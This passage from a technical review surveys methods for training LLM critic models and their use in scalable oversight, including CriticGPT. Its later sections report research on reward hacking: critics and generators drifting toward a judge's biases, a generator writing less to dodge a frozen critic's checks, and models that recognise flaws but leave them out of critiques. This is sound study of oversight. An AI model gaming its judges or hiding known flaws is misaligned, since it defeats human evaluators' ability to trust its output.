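| False alarms, CRITIC-R1 (%) | 5.9 | 5.0 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| Errors caught, untrained critic (%) | 31.1 | 30.1 | 31.8 | 36.6 | 35.8 | 33.1 |
| Errors caught, CRITIC-R1 (%) | 17.6 | 16.7 | 16.2 | 20.3 | 17.8 | 17.7 |

Accuracy rose by 3.0 points on average. Training cut false alarms by almost two-thirds but also nearly halved the share of errors the critic caught. The critic's "incorrect" verdicts were right 74.0% of the time, up from 67.5%.

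This trade seems good for accuracy after revision, because the untrained critic made the results worse than having no critic. However, the trained critic flags only 17.7% of the wrong answers, which makes the trade a poor one for a person who wants to know which answers are wrong. The low detection rate also limits further improvement. About 42% of the original answers were wrong, so repairing every flagged error perfectly would add only about 7 points.

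The researchers also tested the critic after the first stage alone. In the next table, F1 measures the word overlap between the generator's final answer and the reference answer.

| Critic | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA F1 | NQ accuracy | NQ F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6 | 44.5 | 51.6 | 51.4 |
| Untrained | 46.8 | 41.4 | 48.4 | 49.6 |
| First stage only | 48.8 | 47.2 | 53.3 | 52.5 |
| Both stages | 50.6 | 46.3 | 57.5 | 52.2 |

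The second stage, which introduced the diagnostic rewards, raised accuracy by 1.8 points on HotpotQA and 4.2 on NQ, while F1 fell by 0.9 and 0.3 points. The drops in F1 are probably not meaningful. In a related experiment, two runs of the same model on the same HotpotQA questions differed by 7.4 points in F1 and 1.8 in accuracy, so the accuracy gain on HotpotQA is also uncertain. The gain on NQ is more convincing.

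It is unclear which part of the second stage helped, because it added the rewards for location, reason and fix together and also trained the critic for longer. Xiao and colleagues don't report results for a critic trained with one of those three rewards left out, or for a first-stage critic trained for as long.

### Reconciling the repair figures

The paper also reports much larger improvement rates. On HotpotQA, one table gives the full critic an improvement rate of 28.2% and a harm rate of 1.8%, and another reports that revision corrected 38.9% of the initially wrong answers. These figures can't be repair rates in the sense used in this report, because accuracy rose by only 2.0 points. The generator got 51.4% of the questions wrong, so repairing 28.2% of those errors would have raised accuracy by more than 14 points, and repairing 38.9% would have raised it by 20.

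The other results give a rough repair rate. If the generator revises only answers that the critic calls incorrect, revision can damage at most the 5.0% of correct answers that the critic wrongly flags, which is 2.4% of all answers. Repairs must then account for 2.0 to 4.4 points, or about 4–9% of the wrong answers. The published improvement rates probably cover a narrower set of cases, such as answers that the generator revised.

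On NQ, by contrast, the reported corrections are too few to explain the gain in accuracy. The critic flagged about 11.6% of all answers, and 39.4% of the revisions reportedly corrected an error. Those corrections could add at most 4.6 points, but accuracy rose by 5.9, the largest gain in the paper. Revisions after "unsure" verdicts, a different test of correctness or variation between runs could explain the rest, so this gain is also the hardest to attribute to the critic's diagnoses.

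Under the revision instructions, the generator must solve the question afresh, treat the critique only as a hint and ignore any claim it can't confirm. This should limit the harm from bad critiques, but it makes it even harder to attribute repairs to the critique, because some may come from the second attempt itself.

### Training the generator on the same data

Xiao and colleagues also continued to train the generator on the annotated questions, instead of using them to train a critic.

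| Use of the annotated data | NQ accuracy | HotpotQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6 | 48.6 |
| More generator training | 51.7 | 50.5 |
| Critic training | 57.5 | 50.6 |

On HotpotQA, the source of the training questions, training a critic and training the generator further worked equally well. The generator's score is the average of two runs, 49.6% and 51.4%, and the better run beat the critic. On NQ, further generator training brought no improvement, while the critic added 5.9 points. This suggests that learning when to intervene transfers to new kinds of questions better than further practice at answering. Two features of the comparison favour the critic, though. The generator had already trained on these questions, so it had less to gain from them. The system with a critic also used more computation at test time, since it ran a second model and sometimes answered twice.

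### Similar wording is not a correct diagnosis

The rewards for reasons and fixes measure how closely they resemble the teacher's text. Word overlap ignores word order, so some false reasons can score as high as true ones. The table compares three possible reasons with the teacher's reason in the Curie example, "the answer uses the city where she worked, not the city where she was born".

| Critic's reason | True? | Word overlap |
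|---|---|---|
| The answer uses the city where she worked, not the city where she was born | Yes | 1.0 |
| The answer uses the city where she was born, not the city where she worked | No | 1.0 |
| Curie lived in Paris as an adult but came from Warsaw | Yes | 0 |

The second reason reverses the diagnosis but gets the full reward because it has exactly the same words as the first, while the third is accurate and gets no reward. Such reversals will be rare, but a critic can more easily earn partial credit by learning the teacher's stock phrases. The gate doesn't prevent this, because all three reasons can accompany the right verdict.

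*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) shows how badly an overlap score can fail when a system optimises it. It tested scoring responses by their word overlap with the instruction, which gives a perfect score to a response that merely repeats the instruction. On two of four benchmarks, choosing the highest-scoring response from more samples made the results worse. CRITIC-R1 is less exposed because its critic never sees the reference text and so can't copy it directly. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), which trains models to write peer reviews, treats overlap measures only as secondary indicators because optimising them can fail in this way.

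Matching by meaning would be stricter. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model counts a match only if two arguments make the same point and take the same side, and it gives 0 to a critique that keeps repeating itself. *EnGRICH* (2026) also compares critiques claim by claim, and reports how often a right verdict comes with a critique that scores 0.5 or less. Xiao and colleagues compare the critic's locations with the reference locations, but don't test whether its reasons are true. *ADReasoner* (2026), a system that detects Alzheimer's disease from speech, offers another possible safeguard. It adds a reward for reasons that support the predicted diagnosis, because rule-based rewards alone can leave the reasons and the diagnosis inconsistent.

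These remedies and meta-verification still rely on a reference text or a judge. Running the program can provide a label that doesn't depend on anyone's wording. Cao and He trained their critic to predict how a failed program had failed, using seven categories such as syntax error, timeout and failed assertion. Without this part of the training, the average benchmark score fell from 48.3% to 46.7%. But the label is limited, because a failed assertion shows that the program returned the wrong value, not which mistake in the code caused it.

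### Repair without error categories

A critic could also choose a repair directly, without diagnosing the error first. Zhang, Peng and Weng (2026), in *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation without Taxonomy-based Error Categorization*, argue that models often misclassify errors, and that a wrong category leads to the wrong repair. In one of their examples, the generator has the right documents but does not name the act that governs Indian banks. A critic that attributes this error to the search triggers a new query and another retrieval, when the generator only needed to answer again.

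RePAIR trains a planner that reads the question, the documents, the first answer and a rough estimate of whether that answer is right. The planner writes a sequence of actions chosen from five: rewrite the query, split it into smaller questions, retrieve documents, refine a document and generate an answer. A program carries out the plan, and the plan's reward is the F1 score of the new answer. This reward gives partial credit for refinement and doesn't require anyone to label the error.

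The researchers compare several plans for the same question and train the planner on pairs, using Direct Preference Optimization. For each pair, training minimises

loss = −log σ(β[log ρ(better plan) − log ρ(worse plan)]),

where ρ is the plan's probability under the current planner divided by its probability under the original model. In the first phase, a teacher proposes the plans and knows whether the first answer was right. In the second, the planner proposes its own and sees only a model's estimate. RePAIR therefore removes error categories but keeps a verdict.

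Its main rival, *RAG-Critic* (Dong, Jin and colleagues, 2025), sorts errors into 7 broad types, 19 narrower ones and over 4,000 specific ones. A critic assigns these labels, and a planner uses them to choose actions. The table gives F1 scores with Llama 3.1 8B as the generator. 2Wiki contains questions that combine several facts, and Wizard of Wikipedia contains conversations.

| System | NQ | 2Wiki | Wizard of Wikipedia | Average |
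|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 38.3 | 30.1 | 10.2 | 26.2 |
| RAG-Critic | 42.0 | 33.1 | 11.6 | 28.9 |
| RePAIR | 40.3 | 34.5 | 15.3 | 30.0 |

RePAIR's average is 1.1 points higher, but the lead comes from the conversations. On the two question-answering sets, RAG-Critic averages 37.6 and RePAIR 37.4. The systems also differ in training, since only RePAIR trains its planner on the results of its plans. The experiment therefore shows that a system can do about as well without detailed categories, but not that the categories lowered RAG-Critic's scores.

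RePAIR appears to need fewer actions. Zhang and colleagues report that optimising without error categories reduced retrievals from 310 to 138 on NQ and from 1,563 to 491 on 2Wiki.

The evidence for categories is stronger when there are few of them and each leads to a different repair. Jiao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doctor-RAG*, use four:

- **Format error:** rewrite the final answer.
- **Reasoning error:** keep the documents and reason again from the first wrong step.
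- **Retriever error:** reword a sound query that failed to find the evidence.
- **Search error:** make a new plan, because faulty reasoning produced a bad query.

A diagnosis model identifies the failure category and the earliest failure, and the system keeps everything before that point. The researchers gave each method the same failed attempts by three question-answering systems. The table shows repair rates with Qwen3-8B, averaged over three datasets.

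| Method | ReAct | Search-o1 | Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the whole attempt again | 12.2 | 9.8 | 16.6 |
| RAG-Critic | 13.9 | 9.9 | 12.2 |
| Doctor-RAG | 21.8 | 22.5 | 19.8 |

Doctor-RAG beat a complete rerun in all three cases, though by only 3.2 points for Search-R1, the system that CRITIC-R1 criticises. In an ablation on MuSiQue, the hardest dataset, Jiao and colleagues replaced the four repairs with a generic one, which reduced the gain in exactly matching answers from 11.4 points to 6.3. Restarting from the beginning instead of from the located error reduced the gain to 8.6. They describe larger losses overall, of 7–11 points without categories and 5–9 without location.

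Repairs also succeeded more often after a correct diagnosis (22.1%) than after a wrong one (10.5%), with a diagnosis counted as correct if it agreed with a stronger model. The difference appeared within all four categories (26.5% and 15.8% for reasoning errors, for example), although errors that are easy to diagnose may also be easy to repair.

These results have two limits. The system ran only on attempts known to have failed, so it couldn't damage a right answer. Answers with format errors were already right in substance, so correcting them improves the score more than it improves the answers.

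Much of the disagreement may depend on how reliably a model can assign the categories. Doctor-RAG's diagnosis model matched the stronger model's diagnosis in 81.3% of cases. RAG-Critic's critic judged whether answers were right with 96.2% accuracy on a balanced test, but scored only 42.4 out of 100 at assigning the 19 narrower error types. CRITIC-R1 uses a few broad locations, which is closer to Doctor-RAG's approach. But its generator reads free text instead of following a repair assigned to each category, so Doctor-RAG's results support CRITIC-R1's design only indirectly.

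No one has compared CRITIC-R1 and RePAIR on the same base system. Both report F1 on NQ, where RePAIR added 2.0 points to a base of 38.3 and CRITIC-R1 added 0.8 to a base of 51.4. Based on these numbers, a developer who only wants better answers has little reason to use a critic that gives a full diagnosis. But RePAIR's plans are less useful to a person checking the answer, because an instruction to retrieve more documents doesn't explain what was wrong.

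## Training critics where there is no answer key

An essay, a summary or a research report has no reference answer, so a program can't mark the first draft y or the revision y′ as right. Without the labels z(y) and z(y′), the verdict reward and the repair and damage rates are undefined. A developer can still judge whether y′ is better than y, but the judge is usually a language model, and the refinement reward then reflects its preferences.

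### Scoring a critique by preferences between drafts

Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) call their version of the reward "critique utility" in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*. The generator writes M = 5 revisions from each critique. A judge compares each revision with the original and scores it 1 if it is better, 0.5 if they tie and 0 if it is worse. The judge makes each comparison twice, with the order swapped the second time, because judges often favour the response in a particular position. The critique utility CU(c) is the average of the ten scores.

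The training method, RCO, has the usual goal of raising the reward without moving the critic far from its starting point π₀. The ideal critic for that goal has a known form:

π*(c | x, y) = π₀(c | x, y) × exp(CU(c)/β) ÷ Z,

where β controls how far the critic may move and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Yu and colleagues sample four critiques of each answer, estimate Z as the average of exp(CU(c)/β) over them, and minimise

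loss = ½ [log(π(c | x, y) ÷ π₀(c | x, y)) − (CU(c)/β − log Z)]².

Suppose the four critiques have utilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, and β is 0.5. Then Z is about 3.18, and the loss is lowest when the critic makes the best critique 1.90 times as probable as before, the middle two 0.86 times and the worst 0.38 times. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the pairwise method that RePAIR uses, would treat a pair of critiques with utilities of 0.9 and 0.1 the same as a pair with utilities of 0.6 and 0.5.

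The training data cover dialogue, summarisation, question answering, mathematics and programming. Qwen2.5-72B judged the revisions during training, and GPT-4 judged revisions for 2,500 prompts from other datasets. The table shows critique utility, multiplied by 100, for critics based on Llama 3 8B. The last column shows GPT-4's rating out of 10 for the revisions.

| Source of the critique | Dialogue | Summaries | All five tasks | Rating |
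|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the generator revises unaided) | 75.2 | 77.6 | 72.6 | 5.97 |
| Untrained critic | 75.8 | 78.4 | 75.8 | 6.33 |
| Critic trained on preferences between critiques | 68.7 | 79.0 | 72.9 | 6.07 |
| RCO | 87.0 | 86.0 | 84.3 | 6.62 |
| Untrained Llama 3 70B | 82.6 | 87.8 | 82.2 | 6.44 |

GPT-4 favoured revisions over originals even when the generator had no critique to read, so a utility of 84 overstates how much the critiques helped. In the third row, which is the main comparison, Qwen2.5-72B chose the better of two critiques without seeing the revisions they led to. Training on its choices did not improve revisions overall.

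Some of these tasks do have answer keys, which can be used to check the judge. Revision with RCO's critic led to higher accuracy than revision with the untrained critic, at 71.0% versus 58.1% on GSM8K and 67.7% versus 59.4% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The critic evidently learned more than how to produce revisions that Qwen prefers.

Human evaluators also compared revisions of 200 responses. They preferred the revisions made with RCO's critiques in 47.5% of cases and those made with critiques from the critic trained on critique preferences in 27.0%. Almost all of that lead comes from mathematics and programming. On the 80 dialogue and summarisation responses, RCO won 26 comparisons and lost 25, although GPT-4 had found a large difference in dialogue. Against the untrained critic, RCO won 45 of these 80 and lost 19. So critic training seems to help with open-ended text,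 but the evaluators saw no advantage there in scoring critiques by the revisions they led to. The sample is small, and all these revisions came from one weak generator, Llama 2 7B.

### The same critique, different readers

The evaluators' preferences among critiques poorly predicted how they would judge the revisions. They preferred RCO's critiques to Llama 3 70B's by 50.5 points, but the resulting revisions by only 19.5. In August 2026, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues looked for the cause in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, using 1,000 requests from the benchmark *WritingBench* (2025). In five comparisons, they replaced an 8-billion-parameter critic with one of 32 or 70 billion parameters and kept the draft and the generator the same. In four others, they kept the draft and the critique the same and used a larger generator. The table shows the range of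 changes on a 10-point scale.

| Change | Rating of the critique | How closely the revision followed it | Improvement in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger critic | +0.10 to +0.33 | −0.22 to +0.04 | +0.02 to +0.15 |
| Larger generator | none (same critique) | +1.00 to +1.76 | +0.31 to +0.56 |

Larger critics wrote critiques that the judge rated more highly, but the revisions barely improved. Larger generators gained more from the same critique, and Yu and colleagues also found that stronger generators made better revisions. The generator result is harder to interpret because a 32-billion-parameter model would probably improve a 4-billion-parameter model's draft without any critique, and the comparison has no control for this. Larger generators also followed the advice more closely, which is better evidence that the model receiving the critique matters.

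A good critique may not be followed, as two critiques of a martial-arts story written by Qwen3-8B show. The 8-billion-parameter critic's suggestions were local, such as adding a former rival and developing the mentor, and the generator made most of the changes. The 32-billion-parameter critic's suggestions amounted to a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, the rival's role, the climax, the ending and the dialogue. This critique was rated higher (9.00 against 8.33), but the generator adopted only scattered pieces of it and scored 3.50 for following the advice, compared with 8.75 for the smaller critic's advice. In another case, the larger critic's advice called for a poem of 12 to 14 lines, and the generator wrote 17. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate the pattern, so the cases don't indicate how common it is.

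### Rewarding advice that the generator follows

Kim and colleagues built a reward, TAISCORE, around this problem. The judge, gpt-oss-120B, reads the request, the draft, the critique and the revision together. It gives scores from 1 to 10 for four questions:

- Is the weakness real, specific and important?
- Did the revision follow the advice?
- Did the aspect that the critique addressed improve?
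- Do the critique and the revision stay faithful to the request?

The judge first writes four scores as a form of reasoning, then gives an overall score from 1 to 10. Only the overall score serves as the reward, and no formula connects it to the other four.

Suppose a generator drafts an essay in favour of closing a street to cars but doesn't mention that the shops need deliveries. The table compares three invented critiques of the essay under TAISCORE and the two simpler rewards that the researchers tested.

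| Critique | What the generator does | Reward for the critique alone | Reward for the revision alone | TAISCORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shops need deliveries; add a paragraph on delivery hours | Adds the paragraph | High | High | High |
| Make the essay more convincing | Notices the problem itself and adds the paragraph | Low | High | Low |
| Rebuild the argument around traffic data from five cities | Adds a vague sentence about other cities | High | Low | Low |

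The critic, a Qwen3-8B model, writes four critiques of each draft, the generator revises the draft once using each critique, and GRPO compares the scores. On WritingBench, the generator's drafts scored 72.33 out of 100. Revision raised this to 73.82 with critiques from an untrained gpt-oss-120B, 74.23 with a critic rewarded only for its critiques, 74.44 with one rewarded only for revisions, and 75.11 with the critic trained using TAISCORE. The gain with the TAISCORE critic was almost twice the gain with the untrained critic, which is fifteen times larger.

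### Training the critic and the generator in turn

As with Caddie, a critic can go out of date when its generator improves, so Kim and colleagues alternate between the two models for three rounds:

1. They freeze the generator and train the critic with TAISCORE on 2,000 requests.
2. The updated critic comments on new drafts, and the generator revises them.
3. gpt-oss-120B compares each revision with its draft, without seeing the critique. The researchers keep 2,000 pairs in which it prefers the revision.
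4. They train the generator on these pairs with DPO, so that it learns to write something closer to the revision at the first attempt.

The next table shows the quality of the generator's first drafts after this training, tested without a critic. The HelloBench column covers creative long-form writing, and the last column covers research reports.

| Critic used to train the generator | WritingBench | HelloBench | Research reports |
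|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.33 | 39.14 | 81.89 |
| Untrained gpt-oss-120B | 75.41 | 50.93 | 82.51 |
| 8B, rewarded for revisions alone | 75.63 | 45.14 | 82.38 |
| 8B, TAISCORE | 75.96 | 53.78 | 82.63 |
| 8B, TAISCORE, alternating rounds | 76.72 | 54.62 | 83.15 |

The rise from 72.33 to 76.72 therefore comes from training the generator, not from revising an answer. The untrained critic accounts for 3.1 of the 4.4 points, TAISCORE adds 0.55, and alternation adds 0.76. Part of the gain from alternation may come from the generator rather than the critic, since alternation also gives the generator fresh drafts of its own to learn from. Three rounds with a fixed critic would separate the two effects, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

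The researchers also trained critics for two other generators, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B, and used each critic to train Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B scored 74.62 and 75.08 respectively, compared with 75.96 when it was trained with the critic made for it. Both scores are below the 75.41 it reached with the untrained 120B critic, so the small critic's advantage seems to depend on training it with the same generator it will later help train.

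### Fixing the standard before writing the advice

A critique can also switch standards partway through, scoring a text for clarity and then recommending more examples. *CriticGen* (Du, Zuo and colleagues, September 2026) ties the parts of a critique to a written rubric. One model reads a question and an answer and writes roughly eight criteria for that answer, each with a scale from 0 to 5. A second model takes one criterion at a time and writes a score, a reason for the score, a suggestion and a rewritten answer. The suggestion has to name an edit, such as inserting a missing step before the conclusion. The critic makes the revision itself, so the result doesn't depend on whether a reader can carry out the suggestion.

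Both models learn only by supervised fine-tuning. GPT-5 wrote the training examples, and Du and colleagues kept an example only if Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the answer the same score. The method needs no answer key, but the questions come from mathematics and reasoning datasets, so the results don't show how it would work on essays.

GPT-5 judged 73.2% of the rewritten answers better than the originals and 6.7% worse. The untrained 7-billion-parameter base model scored 69.5% and 10.8%, so training brought a modest improvement on both counts. Writing out the diagnosis, which consists of a reason and a suggestion, seems to matter more. A 4-billion-parameter version improved 73.5% of answers, but only 62.4% when it learned to produce the rewrite alone. It improved 60.5% without just the reason and 61.6% without just the suggestion. Oddly, including only half of the diagnosis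 was slightly worse than including none, and the experiment doesn't explain why. GPT-5 also checked each rewrite only against the criterion that had prompted it, so a rewrite that made an answer clearer but broke the arithmetic could count as an improvement.

### Letting an outside check decide

A program can look up a single claim in a biography, but it can't grade the whole text. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, ICLR 2026) uses such single checks to replace the judge. Let R(x, y, k) be 1 if text y, written for prompt x, meets requirement k, and 0 otherwise. The text is fully correct only if R is 1 for every requirement. Checking every requirement takes a lot of work for a biography and is impossible for a generated program, which can receive endless different inputs. So a critic searches for the requirement the text is most likely to fail. The generator learns to maximise the average of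 R(x, y, k), and the critic learns to minimise it.

For biographies, the critic picks one sentence and identifies a claim in it as false. A validator first checks that the sentence makes that claim. If it doesn't, the critic earns nothing. If it does, the validator uses a tool called FactScore to compare the claim with Wikipedia. The critic earns 1 and the generator 0 if the claim is false, and the rewards are reversed if it is true. This resembles meta-verification, except that the final check is against Wikipedia.

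Training made the critic's objections more precise. Given a biography of the Islamic scholar Amina Wadud, the untrained critic wrongly denied that Wadud was a prominent scholar based in the United States. The trained critic objected to the statement that Wadud had led a Friday prayer in a major American mosque, noting that the prayer took place in a church hall.

The share of correct facts in eight-sentence biographies written by Qwen3-8B rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. Checking every fact during training gave 86.7% and took 5.7 times as many checks. Training against a fixed reward model gave 72.3%.

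Wu and colleagues also tested the 4-billion-parameter model with a frozen critic. The share of correct facts was slightly higher than with a trained critic (82.5% against 81.7%), but the generator achieved this by writing less, with 17.8 correct facts per biography instead of 21.6. It had learned to avoid what the frozen critic checked for. When the validator gave random answers, factuality fell below the untrained model's. In programming, the critic proposes a test input and a reference solution supplies the expected output. The share of tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9% with a frozen critic but stayed above 39% with a trained one.

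RLAC's generator is never given the critique, so the method improves first drafts rather than revisions. It also improves only what the validator can check, so an accurate biography that leaves out the most important event in a person's life receives full reward.

### When both models learn the judge's tastes

A critic can win a judge's approval by improving the text, or by steering the generator towards things the judge happens to like, such as length, headings or a confident tone. In Kim and colleagues' method, gpt-oss-120B both rewards the critic and selects the generator's training pairs, so the two models could drift towards its tastes together. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as

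score = true quality + bias + noise.

A bias that adds the same amount to the score of every revision in a group cancels out of GRPO's advantages, but a bias towards longer texts remains and gives higher rewards to critiques that suggest adding material.

| Method | Source of the reward or training examples | Source of the test scores | Human evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCO | Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4; answer keys and program tests | Critiques and revisions of 200 responses |
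| TAISCORE | gpt-oss-120B | WritingBench's evaluator, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini | First drafts for 50 writing requests |
| CriticGen | GPT-5, filtered by two other models | GPT-5 | Rubrics only |
| RLAC | FactScore; reference programs | FactScore; program tests | None reported |

The objection applies most strongly to CriticGen. GPT-5 wrote the reference scores, and CriticGen's scores correlated with them more closely (0.956) than a prompted GPT-5's did (0.921). This shows that CriticGen imitates the reference scores well, but it is little evidence that the scores are right.

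When a generator is trained directly on one judge's scores, those scores can keep rising after another judge's have started to fall. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini grading its answers against a rubric. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no part in the training, graded a separate test set. Both scores rose until about step 240, when Claude's peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while GPT-4o-mini's continued up to 72%.

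A stronger judge helps, and gpt-oss-120B appears to be a fairly strong one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) examines rubric criteria that, according to the judge used in training, a model had newly learned to satisfy. On medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of these criteria that three frontier models unanimously rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With gpt-oss-120B as the judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

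Even so, the model trained with gpt-oss-120B got worse in ways the rubric didn't cover. The three frontier models chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical prompts when they used the rubric, but chose the untrained model's on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate and much wordier.

This weakens one of Kim and colleagues' safeguards. They had Claude Opus 4.8 rescore 800 revisions, and it agreed with gpt-oss-120B on 77.9% of the pairs that neither judge scored as a tie. But both judges used the same rubric, so Opus would probably miss the same errors if the rubric overlooked them. The critiques also came from Qwen3-8B before critic training could have taught it to exploit the judge.

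Their human evaluation is better evidence. Three students compared first drafts without knowing which model had written them, and the majority decided. The generator trained with TAISCORE beat the untrained one on 42 of 50 requests and lost on 3. It beat the one trained with the 120B critic by 35 to 7, and alternating training beat a single stage by 36 to 5. These margins are much clearer than the half-point differences on WritingBench, so the gains probably don't come only from the judge's bias. But people can share a judge's bias toward long, polished text. The human evaluation also did not cover the research reports.

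The test scores also come from models. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) reports 83% agreement between WritingBench's own evaluator model and human judgements, and *Writer-R1* (2026) found that some rankings on the benchmark change with the evaluator. Small differences in the tables above therefore deserve little weight.

The choice of judge may matter more with some training methods than others. Yu and colleagues repeated RCO with five other judges, including GPT-4o and the critic itself. Four gave almost the same result, and only the least accurate judge gave a clearly worse one. But *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that changing the judge changed the trained generator even when the rubric stayed the same. One likely reason for the difference is that RCO trains on critiques collected beforehand, so the critic can't try new ways to get better ratings from the judge during training, as it can with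 GRPO.

Developers have some partial remedies. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) found that giving judges a rubric made them less susceptible to length, formatting and tone. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) predicts which known flaws of a judge a model will exploit, so developers can screen judges before training. Yang and colleagues drop a random 30–50% of the rubric's criteria at each step so the model can't rely on any one of them. With this change, the independent judge's score on science questions fell by 16 to 18 points instead of 21.5.

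## Critics that help people find errors

Besides guiding a revision, a critique can help a person decide whether an answer is good, which was the original purpose of critic models. Developers train language models partly on human ratings. When answers are too long or too hard to check, raters may reward ones that only look right. Research on this problem is called scalable oversight.

Because there is no revised answer to score, developers ask people to judge the critiques and train the critic on those judgements. But these judges may be no better at checking the work than the people the critic is meant to help. OpenAI ran the two main experiments and dealt with this problem by planting errors in advance.

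### Planted flaws in summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to criticise summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, using supervised fine-tuning on critiques written by people. They also trained the models to predict whether people would find any flaw in a summary, and whether people would judge a particular critique valid and helpful.

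In the main experiment, people listed every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, while others saw eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. The summaries came from the model, from people trying to write good ones, and from people who had deliberately hidden a flaw and recorded what it was.

People who saw the critiques listed about 50% more flaws than people who didn't see them. They found at least one flaw in 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54%, and rated those summaries 4.9 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.6. They also found 45% of the planted flaws, compared with 27%, so the improvement does not come entirely from people accepting bad critiques.

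The writers of the misleading summaries also judged whether the listed flaws were valid. They accepted 71% of the flaws found with help and 73% of those found without it. The number of valid flaws per summary rose from 0.62 without help to 0.96 with it, which implies that the number of invalid ones also rose, from roughly 0.23 to 0.39.

Most of the additional flaws were minor, though people found more serious ones too. The task was fairly easy, taking people about ten minutes at most, so the experiment provides little evidence about work that people can't check by themselves.

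### Flaws that a model recognises but doesn't state

A critic can recognize that an answer is bad but fail to tell its reader what is wrong with it. Saunders and colleagues tested for this by comparing two ways of choosing the better of two answers. The first used the model's own predictions of whether each answer contained a flaw. The second had the model write a critique of each answer and used a person's judgment of how serious a flaw each critique had identified. If the first method picks better answers, the model's predictions contain information that its critiques leave out.

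The predictions worked better for summaries and logic puzzles, while the critiques worked better for addition and reading comprehension. For summaries, the gap between the two was about the same for small and large models. But a gap doesn't prove that the model identified a flaw and left it out of its critique. For example, it may recognise the style of a writer whose summaries are often poor without identifying what is wrong with a particular summary.

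In later OpenAI work on code, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers, separate from their critics, to predict whether someone had inserted a bug into a program. On the tenth of cases where the best classifier was most confidently wrong, the critics caught the bug about 54% of the time. The classifier's accuracy therefore doesn't set an upper limit on what a critic can find.

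### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues called their critic CriticGPT. It belongs to the GPT-4 family and comments on quoted passages of a program. They trained it as follows:

1. A contractor edits a program written by ChatGPT to insert a subtle bug, and describes the bug as if they had found it in a code review.
2. The contractor checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts. (The researchers did not enforce this strictly.)
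3. The contractor compares three model-written critiques with their own description. They rate whether each critique includes the bug, misses other serious problems, or contains trivial or invented ones, and then give an overall rating.
4. A reward model learns to predict the overall ratings.
5. PPO trains the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

Inserting the bug makes the third step much easier, because the contractor already knows one thing that a good critique should mention. Contractors agreed less often about critiques of unmodified programs, and critics trained only on comparisons of those critiques did much worse. The disadvantage of inserting bugs is that CriticGPT learned to overlook kinds of error that were rare among them, a problem that Yang and colleagues also suspected in their critic of table reading.

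A critic that reports more problems catches more real bugs but also invents more. The researchers control this balance with a search at run time, called Force Sampling Beam Search. The search forces the critic to begin by quoting a passage of the program, and samples four continuations. It keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, forces each to quote another passage, and samples four continuations of each. After three such extensions there are 4 + 3 × 8 = 28 candidate critiques. The search returns the one with the highest value of

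reward-model score + λ × number of quoted passages.

Suppose one candidate critique has two comments and a score of 1.0, and another has five comments and a score of 0.4. With λ = 0.1, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the search returns the shorter critique. With λ = 0.3, the totals are 1.6 and 1.9, so it returns the longer one. A developer can therefore make the critic more cautious or more thorough without retraining it. McAleese and colleagues don't know which setting would be best for people who rate answers for training.

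### Person and critic together

The researchers compared CriticGPT with contractors who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. In one condition, the contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and could edit it. Other contractors then compared the critiques without knowing who had written them. The table gives results for natural bugs, which ChatGPT had introduced and an earlier rater had caught.

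| Comparison | How often contractors preferred the first (%) |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT or a person alone | 62.8 |
| A person with CriticGPT or a person alone | 60.4 |
| CriticGPT or ChatGPT | 62.7 |

People wrote more complete critiques with CriticGPT than without it, but these were no more complete than CriticGPT's own. People did make the critiques more accurate. They often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added new ones, and the resulting critiques contained fewer invented or trivial problems than CriticGPT's, though more than those of people working alone. At the same level of completeness, the search produced more of these problems than people working with CriticGPT did, whatever the value of λ.

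These bugs were relatively easy to find, since a person had already found each of them. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs, which were harder to find, but those bugs resembled CriticGPT's training data.

CriticGPT also found problems in answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which contained no code. When it reported a problem, a second rater read the critique and substantially lowered the answer's rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of answers first rated flawless. This is encouraging, but the comparison isn't controlled, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem. Some raters may also have lowered a fair rating because the critique persuaded them.

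One experiment directly measured whether people reached the right judgement, and it found that the critics gave no significant help. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming problem and had 20 minutes to decide which one passed the tests, without running any code. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic had too little computation, because they had sampled many programs to find each pair but only one critique of each program. The critic was an early version without the search, and current models would probably do better.

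### What an invented error costs the reader

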